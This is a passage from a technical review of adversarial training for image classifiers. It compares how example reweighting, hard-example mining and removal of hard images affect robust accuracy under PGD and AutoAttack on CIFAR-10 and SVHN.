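| VIR-AT | Fakorede and colleagues | 6 | +4.84 | +0.29 |
| LRAT | Gao and colleagues | 1.7 | +1.85 | +0.03 |
| ARoW | ARoW paper | 2.8 | +2.40 | +1.70 |
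| VIR-TRADES | Fakorede and colleagues | 1.2 | +2.79 | +2.71 |

Methods with extreme weights lose accuracy under AutoAttack. Milder methods avoid this loss but don't necessarily improve accuracy. LRAT and VIR-AT, which weight the adversarial loss itself, score about the same as ordinary adversarial training. VIR-AT gained almost five points under PGD on CIFAR-10, but its change under AutoAttack ranged only from −0.03 to +0.36 across four datasets and two networks. Gao and colleagues admit that LRAT's improvement under AutoAttack is minor, and LRAT did slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training on their wide network and on SVHN.

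Only ARoW and VIR-TRADES keep a clear gain. Both leave the loss on clean images unweighted, which may keep the model confident enough for PGD to work properly during training. Leaving that loss unweighted isn't enough by itself, though. When Gao and colleagues combined GAIRAT's weights with TRADES, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.15% to 35.29%.

### Do the remaining gains come from the weights?

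VIR-TRADES has the largest gain, but it also strengthens the KL term for every image. The minimum weight is 1.6 and the term's general multiplier is 5, so the total is at least 8, compared with 4 for the TRADES baseline on the ResNet-18. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points, as expected with a stronger KL term. Fakorede and colleagues don't report TRADES with a matching multiplier, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the uneven weights. It may be little, since the hard cat gets only 1.2 times the weight of the easy one.

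Doubling ARoW's multiplier from 2.5 to 5 raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 49.66% to 51.33%, a gain about as large as its entire advantage over TRADES.

ARoW's own comparison is fairer because ARoW and TRADES had almost the same clean accuracy on the ResNet-18 (82.53% and 82.41%). ARoW's gain was smaller on a wide network, where it scored 55.15% under AutoAttack and TRADES scored 54.66% when both used softened labels. Each figure is an average over three runs with a standard error of at most 0.14 points, so the half-point gain is probably real.

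ARoW's gain over TRADES also depends on weight averaging. Without averaging, ARoW scored 52.95% and TRADES 53.16%. The paper suggests that ARoW's weighting makes the averaged models more varied, which is similar to the reason Hwang and colleagues originally gave for resampling.

Another experiment makes it harder to credit the gains to the emphasis on hard examples. The ARoW paper also tested CoW, a version that gives the KL term more weight when the model is confident and correct on the clean image, which is roughly the opposite of MART's rule. Under the improved PGD with a scale-free loss, CoW scored 54.79%, compared with 55.17% for ARoW and 51.87% for MART. Favouring images the model already classifies well was therefore almost as good as favouring those that are vulnerable to attack. The two rules can overlap, because a model may be confident about a clean image and still misclassify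 it under attack.

### What this means for resampling

Hwang and colleagues ran two checks for gradient masking, and neither would rule out the kind found in GAIRAT. In one, the 1,000-step PGD attack barely lowered HEM-1's accuracy. But those steps used the same cross-entropy loss at the same scale, and GAIRAT also held up against attacks with more steps.

The other check removed the perturbation limit and ran PGD for 100 steps, which reduced accuracy to zero. This check is useful for detecting severe masking. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that a model for reading marked ballots still classified 16% of images correctly under a gradient attack with no effective limit. Passing the check is weaker evidence that masking is absent, because an attack that can replace the whole image eventually succeeds even if it follows a poor direction, which could make it fail at 8/255.

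Hwang and colleagues also used a version of CW that penalizes large perturbations. Under this attack, HEM-1's accuracy was 81.66%, compared with 78.10% for plain adversarial training. However, the attack was weak, lowering HEM-1's accuracy by only about two points from its clean level. Its strength also depends on the scale of the model's outputs. When outputs are smaller, the penalty counts for more and keeps perturbations smaller, so a model with outputs close together could look more robust than it is.

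None of this shows that mining causes masking. Nobody has tested the mined models with AutoAttack or rescaled outputs, so their robustness to those attacks is unknown.

There are good reasons to expect mining to avoid GAIRAT's collapse. Its ratio of three is thousands of times smaller than GAIRAT's. When the model misclassifies 40% of images, correctly classified images still make up a third of the draws, and each contributes its full loss, so training keeps making the model more confident about them.

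Even a mild emphasis on hard examples can produce a gain that exists only under PGD. In one ablation, Gao and colleagues used only PGD examples and weighted each by $2\sqrt{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. An image with a $p$ of 0.1 counts three times as much as one with a $p$ of 0.9, which is close to the ratio in offline mining. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, accuracy rose from 51.16% to 52.66% under PGD-20 but fell from 48.57% to 47.72% under AutoAttack. The repeated tests seem to vary only the attack's random starting points, so differences between training runs could explain part of the fall.

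Resampling might do better than this because each repeat of an image gets a fresh attack, and the averaging may help as it did for ARoW. A collapse as large as GAIRAT's would be surprising, but losing most of HEM-1's 2.48-point gain would be much less so.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual standard. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) says it is widely considered the most reliable benchmark and uses it to test additions to plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART.

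MART continues to do worse as attacks get stronger. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) raised the number of attack steps from 10 to 500 to check for masking, and reports that MART's accuracy fell sharply. This agrees with the earlier AutoAttack results. On the wide network that Fakorede and colleagues tested, MART beat plain adversarial training by 2.00 points under PGD-100 but trailed it by 0.69 points under AutoAttack.

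Checking for scale problems now also takes much less computation. Yu and colleagues rescale the outputs before each attack step, using a factor calculated from the current outputs, so they don't need to search for a good constant. Their attack used 100 steps, compared with at least 4,900 for AutoAttack, and came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's result on 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models. Testing HEM-1 this way would take about a million passes, less than 1% of the computation needed to train it.

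The exception was a model trained with MMA, which gives each image its own perturbation limit. Its accuracy was 47.05% under the rescaled attack but 39.76% under AutoAttack. A method that treats images differently from one another can therefore have weaknesses that the rescaled attack misses, so the full AutoAttack is still worth running on mined models.

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* provides the best recent evidence for the opposing view, that training should ease the pressure to fit hard examples. Its label softening gained 2.23 points on CIFAR-10 under A³, an attack that chooses its random starting points adaptively and drops some images to save computation. Among methods that emphasize hard examples, ARoW gained between 0.5 and 1.7 points over TRADES under AutoAttack, and the one-vs-the-rest loss of Kanai and colleagues gained 1.2 to 1.4 over plain adversarial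 training. The baselines differ too much to rank these methods. Results under strong attacks are strong evidence against extreme weights, but both kinds of method keep modest gains.

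## Whether the two sides mean the same hard examples

Studies report gains in robustness both from favoring hard images and from removing them, possibly because they mean different things by "hard". Researchers also disagree about which methods favor hard images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues say that MART gives misclassified images less weight, but Ge, Li and colleagues say in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023) that it makes the model learn more from them. MART's formula gives hard images extra weight, which supports Ge and colleagues.

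### Which images, and how many

The main studies on CIFAR-10 differ in how they measure hardness, how many images they treat as hard and what they do with them:

| Study | Measure of hardness | Share of training set | Action | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues, HEM-1 | The current averaged model misclassifies the image under attack | Every failure (number not reported) | Triple the chance of drawing it | +2.48 (PGD-10) |
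| *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* | The model misclassified it most often during training | 10% | Remove it | +0.76 (A³) |
| The same paper | The same | 20% | Remove it | +1.56 (A³) |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues, offline | A model that never trained on it gives the correct class a low probability | 0.2% to 1.2% | Remove it for the whole run | −1.36 to +1.32 (probably PGD) |
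| Azizmalayeri and colleagues, online | The current model gives the correct class a low probability | 0.2% | Leave it out for one epoch | +1.24 (probably PGD) |
| Liu and colleagues | The current model gives the correct class a low probability under attack | All images, by degree | Reduce its weight | +0.92 (AutoAttack, fine-tuning with extra data) |

Mining probably favored far more images than the removal studies discarded. When Lin and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 training images with only three steps, their model misclassified 46% of them. If the share was similar for Hwang and colleagues, mining favored more than twice as many images as were discarded in the largest removal in the table, at least early on.

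The two sets of images should still overlap heavily, because hardness is fairly stable. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, trained two networks from different random starting weights and ranked all the training images by their loss under attack. The rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.85, so the networks mostly agreed on which images were hard. Mining would therefore favor most of the images that a removal study would discard, until the model learns them.

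Both approaches could work if the very hardest images do harm and the moderately hard ones help. In the removal experiments, removing more than the hardest fifth lowered robust accuracy, which gives some support for this. If the model misclassifies 40% of the images, mining gives extra training to a harmful fifth and a useful fifth, and the benefit could outweigh the harm.

The benefit would have to be large, though. At a 40% error rate, HEM-1 draws each hard image 1.67 times per epoch, compared with once under BOOT. Removing the hardest fifth gained 1.56 points, so if the harm is proportional to the number of draws, the extra draws should take away about another point. HEM-1 beat BOOT by 2.89 points, so the change in how often it draws the other images would have to add almost four. These figures come from different networks and attacks, so this estimate is rough.

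The attack used for testing may matter as much as the definition of a hard example. Removing the hardest 10% of images raised accuracy under A³ but slightly lowered it under PGD. Hwang and colleagues tested mining mainly with PGD, so they could have missed some of the harm it does.

When very few images are removed, the choice of hardness measure seems to matter less than chance. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also tried a score based on how far an image's internal features lie from those typical of its class, relative to those typical of the whole dataset. They removed between 100 and 600 images in each of eight runs, and robust accuracy ranged from 43.94% to 49.78%. They conclude that their method works with either measure, but the eight runs average 48.15%, slightly below the 48.42% they got without removing any images.

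### Does the timing explain it?

Hard images may help early in training and do harm after the learning rate drops, when the model starts to memorize them.

This makes it harder to explain why mining works, because Hwang and colleagues start mining at epoch 100, when the baseline's learning rate has just dropped to 0.01. If hard images become harmful at that point, it is a bad time to start showing them more often.

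Their learning rate of 0.04 at that point may limit the harm, because larger steps may make it harder for the model to learn small exceptions for single images. Weight averaging may also help by cancelling out some of the memorizing. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, adding weight averaging to label softening raised accuracy under A³ from 53.98% to 55.91%, so averaging can help even when softened labels already discourage memorizing.

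Reporting the best checkpoint could hide any remaining harm. If that checkpoint came at epoch 105, the model had only five epochs of mining, but Hwang and colleagues don't report when it came or the model's final accuracy. On SVHN they used their method from the start of training because the point at which overfitting began varied too much. Those results were too erratic to show whether starting earlier makes mining better or worse.

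Mining may speed up the memorizing of mislabeled images, but it stops giving them triple weight once the model has memorized them. After the model memorizes a mislabeled frog, for example, it predicts the image's assigned label even under attack, so HEM-1 no longer favors the image.

### Small losses late in training

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, seem to attribute robust overfitting to the opposite kind of image, those with small loss. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and left out images according to their current loss under attack. Robust overfitting disappeared when they left out small-loss images from the start of training, but remained when they removed large-loss images at epoch 100.

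But they also found that most of the overfitting came from images whose loss became small only after epoch 100. The truck half hidden behind a tree, for example, had a loss of 3.0 for 80 epochs and 0.29 for the last 20. Liu and colleagues would rank it among the hardest images because of its high average loss, while Yu and colleagues would count it as a small-loss image by the end. Mining would favor it for the first 80 epochs and then stop, so all three could be singling out the same image at different times.

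The remedies are also more similar than they sound, because both stop training the model to be more confident about an image once the correct class reaches a set probability. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, an image drops out of training only while its loss is below a threshold. A threshold of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.22. A softened label sets a lower probability for harder images.

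Dong and colleagues blame the labels, because assigning complete confidence to one class may be inappropriate for an image so close to the boundary that an attack can make it ambiguous. Their remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the model's past predictions for each image and penalizes the model when its predictions move far from that average. They also tested co-teaching, in which two models train together and each filters out suspect images for the other.

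Both groups used a ResNet-18 and AutoAttack, and their baselines are almost identical:

| Training method | Tested by | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | Yu and colleagues | 47.99% | 42.08% |
| Loss scaling | Yu and colleagues | 28.12% | 26.93% |
| Weight perturbation | Yu and colleagues | 50.70% | 50.32% |
| Plain adversarial training | Dong and colleagues | 47.74% | 41.84% |
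| Co-teaching | Dong and colleagues | 49.60% | 48.49% |
| Temporal ensembling | Dong and colleagues | 50.59% | 49.62% |

Weight perturbation shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss on small-loss images, then trains the network from there. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) found that this method cut the share of training images with a loss below 0.5 from over 40% to about 20% by the end of training. But Yu and colleagues' main results compare it only with plain training, so they don't show whether targeting small-loss images works better than an earlier method that perturbs the weights for every image.

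Co-teaching is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' result, because it filters out images whose labels look wrong and removes most of the overfitting. Timing may explain the difference, since co-teaching filters images during training while Yu and colleagues removed large-loss images at epoch 100. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* reports an intermediate result. Removing the 5,000 hardest images raised its model's robust accuracy at the end of training to 48.81%, still below the 51.80% that plain training reached at its best checkpoint. Perhaps the model memorized the next hardest images instead.

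Both groups also note that robust overfitting disappears when the perturbation limit is small. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that small-loss images do harm only when they are ill-suited to training against a strong attack. Dong and colleagues interpret it as evidence that ordinary labels suit small perturbations better than large ones. The observation fits both explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

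Loss scaling multiplies the loss of a small-loss image by 1.5 divided by that loss, so an image with a loss of 0.1 gets a weight of 15. This weighting is roughly the reverse of GAIRAT's, but it failed in the same way, raising accuracy under PGD-20 from 52.29% to 56.90% while lowering it under AutoAttack by almost 20 points. Both sides should therefore be wary of very uneven weights, which can apparently make accuracy under PGD misleading whichever images they favor.

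Yu and colleagues also tried giving small-loss images less weight, which is closer to mining, but robust overfitting continued and robustness got worse. This is some evidence that mining could hurt robustness without weight averaging, although their weights are often much more extreme than those of Hwang and colleagues. Yu and colleagues count an image with a loss of 0.15 a tenth as much as normal, while mining draws an easy image a third as often as a hard one.

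### Do weights matter if the model can fit everything?

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that reweighting training examples may have little lasting effect. They trained a network, without adversarial attacks, to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each. In different runs, they made one class count up to 256 times as much as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the weights had no clear relationship to that number.

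This is probably because the network can classify every training image correctly, so it doesn't have to get one image wrong to get another right. Cross-entropy still rewards higher confidence, so the outputs keep growing. Tripling an image's weight has about the same effect as shifting its lead over the other class by $\ln 3$, or 1.1, which is 22% of a lead of 5 but only 2% of a lead of 50.

When a straight boundary can separate the two classes, training a linear model provably converges to the boundary with the largest margin, which depends on where the nearest examples are and not on how often they appear. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops this theory further and extends it to learned weights. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for adversarial training of a linear model, if the boundary can separate the classes even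 under attack.

So mining and removal aren't really opposites. In the linear case, repeating a hard image doesn't change the final boundary, but removing it can, because the hardest images determine where the boundary lies. Byrd and Lipton found a similar difference in their network. Permanently removing many images of one class changed the network's predictions, and adjusting the weights to compensate didn't restore the balance.

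Weighting examples has a lasting effect when the model can't fit them all. Suppose two nearly identical pictures have the labels "cat" and "dog", and the model can't tell them apart. With equal weights, its best prediction for both is 50% cat and 50% dog. If the cat picture has triple weight, the best prediction is 75% cat, however long training continues.

Whether robust training error stays above zero depends on the network and the training method. Dong and colleagues' 28-layer wide network reached almost 100% robust accuracy on its training images when trained without the usual measures against overfitting. With TRADES, it could fit attacked images with completely random labels, but with plain PGD training it couldn't, apparently because the gradients were too unstable. Smaller networks are much further from fitting all their training images. In *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial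 Overfitting*, a ResNet-18 gave the correct class an average probability of only about 0.5 on its training images after the learning rate dropped.

Hwang and colleagues used a similar small network and mined for only 100 epochs, so their example weights should still matter. Their network also used batch normalization. Byrd and Lipton found that batch normalization preserves some of the effect of example weights, as does a penalty on large network parameters. The fading of this effect therefore probably doesn't explain the conflict, but mining may help less in larger networks that train for longer.

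Changing an image's label often works better than changing its weight, possibly because a softer label changes the answer the model should give even if the model can fit every image. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches in a fast version of adversarial training. Reducing the weight of hard images gave 46.15% accuracy under AutoAttack, while labels partly based on the model's own predictions gave 51.17%.

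### Accuracy and robustness need different images

Ge and colleagues argue that hard images mainly help clean accuracy and easy images mainly help robustness. They scored each image by a running average of the probability the model assigned to its correct class under attack. They then changed how TRADES treated the hardest 30% and the easiest 30% of CIFAR-10 after the learning rate dropped at epoch 50.

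Giving the clean loss on hard images 1.5 times its usual weight raised clean accuracy but caused severe robust overfitting. Halving the usual weight reduced the overfitting but lowered clean accuracy a lot. Changing the weight of the clean loss on easy images made little difference, probably because the model had already learned them.

The KL term showed the opposite pattern. Strengthening it on easy images improved robustness with a smaller loss of clean accuracy than strengthening it on hard ones. But to get a comparable effect, Ge and colleagues had to raise the weight from 6 to 18 for easy images, compared with 6 to 8 for hard ones.

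These results fit the removal experiments, in which discarding the hardest fifth of the images raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. Someone who cares about both could therefore reasonably keep hard images that someone who cares only about robustness would discard. The full method of Hwang and colleagues raised both accuracies, with clean accuracy on the small network going from 82.91% to 83.85%, but that comparison also includes weight averaging and a higher learning rate.

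Ge and colleagues then let the weight on the KL term rise steadily from the hardest image to the easiest. This gave a better trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-20. ARoW, which weights the same term in the opposite direction, also improved on TRADES, so the direction of the weighting may matter less than either side assumes.

The best evidence for Ge and colleagues' approach under a strong attack comes from single-step training, where they used larger attack steps on easy images and smaller ones on hard images. With GradAlign, which is designed to prevent sudden collapse, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 38.41% to 40.58% and clean accuracy rose slightly. With a simpler single-step method, varying the step size prevented collapse and raised clean accuracy by 13 points, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 1.67 points.

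### Does more data reduce the conflict?

Memorizing should matter less when the training set is large and the model sees each image only a few times. This is important in practice because some of the most robust models train on large numbers of generated images.

Label softening helped less when the training set included extra unlabeled images. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, it raised accuracy under the A³ attack by 1.11 points with TRADES alone and by 0.55 points with robust self-training, which uses those images. But the gain was also 0.55 points with weight perturbation and no extra data, so the smaller gain might only mean that a better baseline is harder to improve.

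Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments are a more direct test because they varied how often the model saw each additional image. On CIFAR-10, their full method, which includes lower weights for hard images, gained 0.58 points under AutoAttack when the model saw each additional image once and 1.50 points when it saw each one five times. This increase is expected if repetition leads to memorizing. But on SVHN, the same method gained 1.72 points when the model saw each additional image only once, so memorizing those images is unlikely to be the whole explanation.
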